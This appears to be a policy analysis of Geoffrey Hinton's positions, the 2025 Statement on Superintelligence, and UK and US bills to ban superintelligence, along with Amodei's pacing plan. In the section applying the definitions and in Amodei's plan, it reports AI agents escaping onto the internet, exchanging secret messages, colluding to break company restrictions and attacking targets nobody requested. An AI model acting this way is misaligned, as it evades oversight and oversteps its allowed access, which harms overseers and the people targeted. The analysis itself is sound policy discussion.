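Reuters used the word "enforce" in its headline, which goes further than the letter. The scientists wanted compulsory reporting but did not ask for the body to have powers to license, inspect or punish anyone. They did not mention superintelligence or propose any limit on model capability. A company could follow all three recommendations while building a superintelligence if it kept the system offline.

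Airgapping a superintelligence would not be safe enough by Hinton's own argument, because it could persuade the people guarding it to let it out. His signature makes more sense as support for a precaution with today's models, and the signatories recommended airgapping "in the short term". They took no side on whether the recent incidents were failures of alignment or of ordinary computer security, and called for work on both. LeCun, who mainly blames engineering failures, still did not sign.

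### November 2026

On 3 November Hinton warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. He also said people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, according to Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported that he thought governments might not regulate the technology properly until after a serious incident. This forecast is discouraging because governments that wait for a disaster may use up most of the year or two he thinks they have.

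In an article on 20 November, Channel 4 News's Kennedy placed Hinton in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which was the reporter's phrase, not Hinton's. Hinton himself only asked whether someone should join a company like Anthropic in the hope that the more careful developer gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He was more direct about research, saying people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. He had made much the same complaint in Toronto almost three years earlier.

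### One policy or several

These proposals would be consistent if Hinton wanted to ban superintelligence and regulate all less capable AI. Each applies to different systems or at a different stage.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Stage | What would ease the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (October 2025) | Superintelligence | Before anyone builds it | Scientific consensus on safety, among other conditions |
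| Slowdown (September 2026) | Frontier models | Development | Better understanding and control |
| Pre-release approval (October 2026) | Frontier models | Before release | Proof that satisfies a regulator |
| Containment (October 2026) | Models that can hack | Testing and use | Agreed standards for safer access |

A government could adopt all four at once. On this reading, Hinton was talking about the technology as a whole when he said that AI would not stop, so he could expect AI to continue and still oppose building superintelligence. The best evidence for this reading is the ABC interview, in which he supported a slowdown and called it foolish to build superintelligence before solving the problem of control.

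Pre-release approval also resembles a ban. Selling a new drug is illegal until a regulator approves it, so the rule for medicines is a ban that ends once stated conditions are met. If a government required approval before development rather than before release, and accepted nothing less than scientific consensus as proof, the rule would be very close to the ban proposed in the statement Hinton signed in 2025.

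There is also evidence that he has no settled policy. In 2024 he said that slowing AI was "not feasible", but in 2026 he supported slowing it. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation was not meant to stop people developing things, but the Statement proposes to stop them developing superintelligence. According to 虎嗅网's account, when Raza asked him about stopping, he did not say that one kind of AI should stop and the rest should continue. Most of the proposals also began with other people. The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement, ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, Amodei proposed the slowdown, and the comparison with medicines came up at a meeting Hinton attended.

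Hinton's statements about slowing AI development partly conflict. He changed his mind about whether a slowdown was worth attempting, but he still doubts that every company and country would take part. His other proposals are compatible, probably because he tends to endorse whatever seems likely to reduce the danger, not because he designed them as a set.

A government that wanted to combine these proposals would still have to decide where superintelligence begins, and Hinton offered no test for that in any of them. Without a test, a regulator could approve a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and eventually approve a superintelligence without ever applying the ban.

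## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories want the ban kept in place until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

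The signatories want the ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold. This is close to a conditional prohibition, which ends once its conditions hold, but it would let a government keep the ban even after both were met. That probably helped to attract people who disagree about whether superintelligence should ever exist. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry said that it would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never hold and the ban is permanent. Both quotations come from the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the Institute's website dates to March 2026.

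A short preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks", which is a much weaker requirement. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was bad at judging people might count as superintelligence under Hardin's definition but not under the statement's.

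### What each condition requires

Consensus that development "will be done" safely is harder to reach than consensus that it can be. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could build a controllable superintelligence, yet doubt that competing companies would take the same care. In March 2026 the Institute organised a broader text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. As it appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, the Declaration repeats both conditions but uses "can be done" instead of "will be done". The drafters may not have meant to change the meaning, but a law would have to use one wording or the other.

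The condition about the public addresses different worries from the preamble, which lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and civil liberties alongside extinction. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put most people out of work and give those owners enormous power. Scientists could certify that such a system is controllable, but they would have no authority to accept its other effects on everyone's behalf.

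The statement does not specify whose public must agree or how large a majority would be "strong". The first omission is a problem because a superintelligence built in one country would affect people in all the others, who have no vote there.

### The two letters of 2023

The Institute had also organised the pause letter of March 2023, which Hinton did not sign. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the laboratories did not pause.

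That letter would have imposed a fixed minimum pause on work the companies were about to do. The 2025 Statement has a much higher threshold and no fixed period. The blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should therefore expect the ban to have little effect on AI development until then. This is less reassuring to anyone who thinks, as Hinton now does, that only a year or two remains to prepare.

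The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, declared in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no law or particular action, so Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could all sign it and continue developing AI.

Hinton had also signed the extinction statement. He did not sign the Institute's earlier call for restraint, the pause letter, but he supported the 2025 Statement. Like Hinton, thezvi signed the Statement. thezvi had declined to sign the pause letter, and complained that critics had used it ever since to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

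### Who signed and who did not

The first signatories had an unusually wide range of backgrounds and political views. They included Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories were Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, a papal adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

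The signatories had different objections. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, which today's chatbots could do. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral, unnecessary and dangerous. His first two objections would apply even if the machines were proven safe.

On launch day, 22 October, the Statement had more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Later that day the Future of Life Institute put the total above 15,000. thezvi soon counted 32,214, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. The Statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site gives 134,015, and the Institute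 does not explain the difference.

Institute staff remove duplicate and spam signatures and check email addresses, but members of the public can sign, so the total mostly measures how far the campaign has spread. The expert signatures cannot establish a scientific consensus either, because experts who disagree with the statement have no reason to sign it.

Futurism noted that neither Altman nor Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, had signed. Altman had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. His not signing the new one doesn't mean he had changed his mind about the danger, since it would forbid something his company was trying to build. At least one OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, did sign.

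Some laboratory leaders and staff have since moved partway toward the Statement's position. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request is milder than the Statement's because a government could build those tools and never use them.

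### The polling

The Institute released a poll with the Statement. According to the launch announcement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

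Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including strategic planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. This could have made some respondents more cautious, although few believed it. The pollsters then asked how companies should develop each kind.

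| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% combines the first two answers about superhuman AI and is a fair measure of how many people opposed building superintelligence at the time. But only about a third of respondents chose a ban that could later be lifted, as the Statement proposes, and almost as many wanted a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions the "never" answers, but Hardin's announcement omits them.

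Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to be everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". If so, it includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business and another 16% whose answers were ambiguous.

Respondents also rated several policies separately. Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, so these answers do not show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

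Respondents who did well on a quiz about current AI were more cautious. Among high scorers, 72% gave one of the first two answers about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Part of that difference may come from the quiz, which gave marks for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

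In June the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and found that a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to an outright ban or no regulation. This is consistent with the earlier poll, since someone can want today's AI regulated and superintelligence banned. But it suggests that campaigners would lose support if voters thought they opposed AI in general. In March Quinnipiac University (2026) had found that Americans had little trust in AI and were more concerned than excited about it. Public buy-in for superintelligence therefore seems a long way off, although people who distrust AI don't necessarily support a ban.

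### How Hinton's sentence differs

Hinton's sentence of 7 September 2026 closely follows the Statement, with four changes.

The statement's "prohibition" becomes "very foolish", a judgement rather than a demand for a rule. Its "not lifted before" becomes a warning against building superintelligence now. In both versions, the wait has no fixed length and depends on what scientists learn.

Hinton's scientific condition is slightly weaker than the Statement's. The Statement requires consensus that development *will* be safe and controllable, whereas Hinton, according to newspaper reports, spoke of whether people *can* control superintelligence and develop it safely. A convincing demonstration in one laboratory might satisfy him without resolving the signatories' worry about what everyone else would do.

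Hinton's wording omits public support, so scientists alone could remove his objection, whereas under the Statement the public could still refuse. He probably hasn't abandoned this second condition, because a month later he told Raza that people should decide which risks society accepts. But that condition had little to do with a warning about losing control. Others had already left it out. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens with only the scientific condition, and Russell described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

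### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the Statement counterproductive and silly, according to thezvi. Ball argued that the signatories had endorsed an appealing principle but avoided the troubling institution it would need. He thought somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it, and that such coordination would give a global body nearly unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is wrong, since the text does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

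Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander similarly argued that a public statement of values lets people discover how many others share them, and that specific plans can follow. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Tegmark is right that people can support a goal before they have a plan, but Ball's answer points to a real difference between child labour and superintelligence. A country can protect its own children by banning child labour, whatever its neighbours do, but a domestic ban on superintelligence would leave it exposed to one built abroad. The Statement does not cover enforcement, which legislators began trying to address with the bills Perrigo described in September 2026.

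Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "never". He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. He had assumed that the drafters included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

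Ball's worry is reasonable if the ban covers any research that might lead to superintelligence, because it could then stop scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. thezvi read the ban as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Most safety research on weaker systems could continue under that reading, though someone would still have to estimate that chance. thezvi also doubted that anyone could strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

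The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, so a government eager to build superintelligence could declare that one does. The poll gives some indication of what the public would accept. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, with national regulators close behind.

One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Russell argued that requiring adequate safety first is not much to ask when the developers themselves admit a significant chance of human extinction. That answers the complaint about the scientific condition fairly well. If nobody ever finds a way to control superintelligence, a permanent ban is the correct result. The condition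 does harm only if a safe method exists and scientists cannot agree that it works.

Russell's defence is weaker for the condition about public support, because people may refuse a technology for reasons unrelated to safety. If "strong" buy-in meant 70% of Americans, developers would have to persuade every respondent in the Institute's poll who did not answer "never".

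## The British and American bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. A law needs an enforcer, a penalty and a definition that a court can apply. The bills are meant to provide all three, whereas the 2025 Statement named no enforcer or penalty.

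Neither bill is likely to pass. Both are stricter than Hinton's statement in that neither ban would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The American ban is permanent, and the British draft has no clause that would lift its ban, so each would last until Congress or Parliament repealed it.

### ControlAI's campaign and Sobel's bill

ControlAI began with a milder request, and its *Campaign Statement* calls only for the binding regulation of powerful AI that Labour had promised in its election manifesto. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel complained that ministers had still not introduced such a bill and proposed regulation to steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. The following month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about its plans for an international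 moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

Before the bill, Sobel had tried to write superintelligence into law through an amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", evade supervision by people and destabilise relations between countries. A system would have to be capable of all three, and of compromising national security autonomously. The bill's definition has neither requirement.

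Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI write the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher (an MP who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson) speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a bill and ask the House for permission to introduce it. One opponent may reply for up to ten minutes. If the House agrees, the bill receives a first reading without debate and the MP names a day for its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principle. The procedure is a poor way to change the law, but it helps MPs get attention because the speech comes early in the parliamentary day, when the chamber is often full.

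Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", in a passage that Pinsent Masons quoted. The bill's definition also treats superintelligence as an enemy, because it compares an AI system with the forces that would have to defend the country from it.

The bill has gone by two names. ControlAI, MLex and Pinsent Masons call it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the title in the last clause of ControlAI's draft. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill and links to Parliament's page for it. UK Parliament's (2026) Commons agenda lists Sobel's motion as "Artificial superintelligence". The shorter name is therefore almost certainly the official one.

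The parliamentarians who wrote to Andy Burnham on 11 September included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of the Labour left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, all signed. They asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing". A government could reject the bill and still pursue an agreement through the G20.

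Sobel's bill had its second reading set for Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills like this one usually wait behind those of MPs who won a place in a ballot. When time for debate runs out, a single MP can stop any remaining bill by calling "object". It is unclear whether the Commons reached Sobel's bill that day. Its prospects were already poor because ministers had decided by 8 September not to back it and were considering narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

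### What the British bill would prohibit

ControlAI published a draft of the bill, and the text that Sobel presented may differ from it. But the definition seems to be the same, since Pinsent Masons quoted almost identical words when the bill reached Parliament. It covers an AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work.

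It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally, or to recklessly take a substantial risk of developing one or of helping someone else develop one. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary industry code would be a defence. Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be a separate offence.

The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What it covers | Main restriction |
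|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, and anything else ministers add | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Prohibited |

A skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it with no more than nominal human involvement. A program that finds security flaws for a human expert to exploit would not have the hacking skill, but an agent that broke into a network by itself would. The required precautions would include filtering training data and making sure training does not reward the forbidden skills.

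A developer who improves one of the four skills can also face the much more serious charge of developing a superintelligence. If the improvement is material, a court must presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. To convict, the court must still find that the developer ignored that risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have.

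An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater, and a further daily fine while the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware involved, apart from anything needed as evidence. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research, so a manager could in principle receive a life sentence for running a team of autonomous AI researchers, even if they never came close to building superintelligence.

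Failing to take the required precautions is a lesser offence that carries a fine. The draft's clause on the fine mistakenly cites the subsection about ministers reviewing their own risk assessment instead of the one that creates the offence. Parliament would normally correct an error like this in committee, but it is a sign that the text is far from ready to use.

Some of the prohibitions would also have no effect when the Act came into force, because the Home Secretary must first make regulations that specify the precursors. The draft sets no deadline for these regulations, so a government that disliked the law could delay its most immediate restrictions by delaying the regulations.

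Work done entirely abroad would be legal, so an American company could train a model in the United States with no British staff on the project. But the draft treats work as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. The ban would therefore probably still apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, if it trained a model in an American data centre while its British staff ran the project.

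Because of that limit, the bill also requires the Home Secretary to try to secure a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The minister would have to hold at least one international meeting of ministers every six months and report to Parliament each year. In case these efforts fail, another section requires plans for the armed forces, police and intelligence services to use if somebody builds a superintelligence anywhere in the world, and an exercise every six months to test the plans.

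### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Some newspapers reported the announcement as the introduction. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, described "forthcoming legislation". The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled the text, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Senate version is now S. 5493.

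The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between 3 and 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition apparently omitted "match". The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call and the Associated Press likewise wrote of AI that "exceeds" human cognition or ability.

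Both versions include an alternative test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. The American bill is close to the British one on this test.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar call the pause temporary, but it could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the department or the Senate were slow to confirm its leaders.

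After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. These rules go further than the pre-release approval Hinton praised in October, because the regulator would be involved before a dangerous model existed. The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence, and would use tools such as export controls to prevent it abroad.

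People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

Some employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Some campaigners who shared the sponsors' fears were less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited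 Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach".

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much smaller AI measures. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Applying the definitions to a model of late 2026

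OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, a lower standard than superintelligence, so Astra is a useful test of what each definition would cover.

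| Definition or restriction | Would it cover Astra? |
|---|---|
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (2025 Statement) | No |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (American summary, 3 September) | Probably |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (American bill, 23 September) | Depends on which humans |
| Can seriously damage national security by defeating public authorities (British draft) | Probably not |
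| Shows any one precursor trait (American bill) | Almost certainly |

The Statement's definition is the easiest to apply. Astra would have to surpass the best specialists in nearly every field, and even Brockman claimed far less than that.

The summary of 3 September had a much lower threshold. If Brockman was right, Astra matched human reasoning in general and would have been an illegal superintelligence on the day both were announced. The sponsors may have noticed the problem, because removing "match" raises the threshold. But neither American version, as its sponsors and reporters describe it, specifies which humans to compare AI with. Astra probably beats a typical adult at most written intellectual work, but probably not the leading expert in most fields. A court would have to choose the comparison, and its choice could decide whether the country's most widely used AI products were legal.

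The British bill defines superintelligence by how dangerous a system is rather than by its general ability. The definition would exclude an AI that was superb at mathematics and law but could not get past the police or the army, and it could include a specialised hacking system that was useless at everything else. This fits the bill's purpose, since Sobel presented it as a matter of national security, but it differs somewhat from what Hinton means by "superintelligence".

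The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own. If a hostile state used an AI tool that it fully controlled to get past Britain's intelligence services and shut down the country's power stations, a prosecutor could argue that the tool was a superintelligence because it had caused serious damage by circumventing a public authority. ControlAI's earlier definition, which included the word "autonomously", would have excluded this case.

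There is some reason to worry that Astra could do such a thing. Sanders's Senate office described an incident that came to light in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But those were different agents, and evading a company's monitoring is much easier than defeating a state's armed forces, police or intelligence services. On a natural reading, the British definition does not yet cover any public model, though it could cover one long before the Statement's definition does.

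### Why the precursors matter more today

The American bill would affect existing models most immediately through a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and companies could not use one in-house, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The characteristics include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify the system's own functions.

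In that article Del Schlangen points out that Sanders and Casar, when they introduced the bill, said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. If that is true, the bill would outlaw those models immediately. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which could also be true, because many simpler systems have none of the six traits. But leading models like Astra almost certainly have at least one, and the ban on possession could extend to an individual who had downloaded an open-weight model.

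The British draft, by contrast, would make it an offence to improve a model's precursor skill or to fail to take precautions against improving it, but not to have a model with such a skill. OpenAI could in principle go on offering Astra in Britain, but a British laboratory that trained a model to be better at hacking would risk prosecution. Ministers could still order a company to stop using a model for up to six months at a time if its skills had become a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no rule.

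The American bill could take widely used products away from the public to prevent superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The British draft avoids that disruption but leaves today's most dangerous models in use unless a minister intervenes.

### Can a developer know where the line is?

Criminal law is supposed to let people work out in advance whether their plans are illegal. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this principle, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. A ban based on what a model can do makes the principle hard to satisfy, because a developer can know a model's size and training data beforehand but often discovers its abilities only after training it. Under the British definition, the developer would also have to predict how the model would fare against the army, which nobody can test directly.

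Even after a government test, a developer might not know how close its model had come to the legal limit. Under the draft, inspectors could test a company's model without letting the company observe, and could forbid the company to keep the detailed results. These rules have a sensible purpose, since a company that knew the test could train its model to pass.

Supporters of a ban can reply that precursors provide the clear legal line that superintelligence itself lacks. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, said that countries could prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications", as California Insider reported. The restrictions on precursors are meant to work roughly like a speed limit, which can be enforced with a speedometer, while a law against dangerous driving requires judgement.

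How well that works varies widely by precursor. The American threshold of 10^25 operations is the clearest, because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. But training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing power as training methods improve. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more of the systems that worried Sanders and Casar. The British draft uses computing power only to track who might be building what, and does not cap it.

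The British draft defines the skills much less clearly. An improvement is "material" if an expert would regard it as a meaningful increase. Ministers could set numerical thresholds, but courts would treat these as evidence and not as conclusive, so a developer who stayed below them could still be prosecuted. Failing to take a required precaution can be enough to prove recklessness, but the draft has no rule that taking all of them protects a developer from the charge.

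General improvements make this harder still. A model that becomes better at programming will usually become better at hacking too, since both depend on understanding code. The draft accounts for this by requiring ministers to regulate abilities that could carry over to a forbidden skill. That is reasonable if the aim is safety, but it would bring much ordinary work on frontier models under suspicion. Miotti's assurance is probably right about specialised applications, but it offers little to a company that makes a general-purpose model.

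For automated AI research, the British draft gives a rule that a company could follow. It prohibits systems that shape the aims or methods of research unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could comply by having a scientist approve each stage, but it might also comply if the scientist approved hundreds of proposals without reading them. The draft's section on precursor skills disregards human involvement that is merely "nominal or perfunctory", but this rule does not repeat those words.

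The American version has the opposite fault, because it applies to any system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, even if nobody uses it that way. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but a system that can automate the research would be illegal however fast the research went.

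Precursors can therefore give developers more warning than the definitions of superintelligence do, but the leading companies have already reached or passed the point at which that warning comes. Better drafting could not entirely fix this. To stop a development before it becomes dangerous, lawmakers have to restrict something that comes earlier, and in late 2026 frontier models already do many of the things that lawmakers could plausibly restrict.

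In November Casar began to favour a narrower law. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. Such a law could exempt models that only deceive people or hack, and would focus on the process most likely to produce superintelligence quickly. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Schlangen notes that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

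## The case for slowing or licensing AI instead of banning superintelligence

Many people who share Hinton's fear of losing control to AI do not want to ban superintelligence. Some would slow AI companies down or send inspectors into them, and others would give a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most developed argument for slowing down in an essay published on 12 September 2026, four days after Sobel introduced his bill.

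### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Under his proposal, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Two developments persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, also alarmed him. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within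 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

That forecast is one of the better reasons to prefer pacing to a ban. A swarm that could hijack the internet might still be worse than human experts at most things, so a ban that used the 2025 Statement's definition of superintelligence might not cover it. The forecast also puts the danger between March and September 2027, which leaves a legislature very little time to write a new criminal law, whereas a company can change how it works immediately.

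Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
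2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Each step requires more people to agree than the last. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Evaluators would watch training, so they could catch problems that pre-release approval, the remedy Hinton praised in October, might come too late to prevent.

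The second step needs rival companies to cooperate, and Amodei said that some useful forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about these rules already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. The third step needs China's cooperation.

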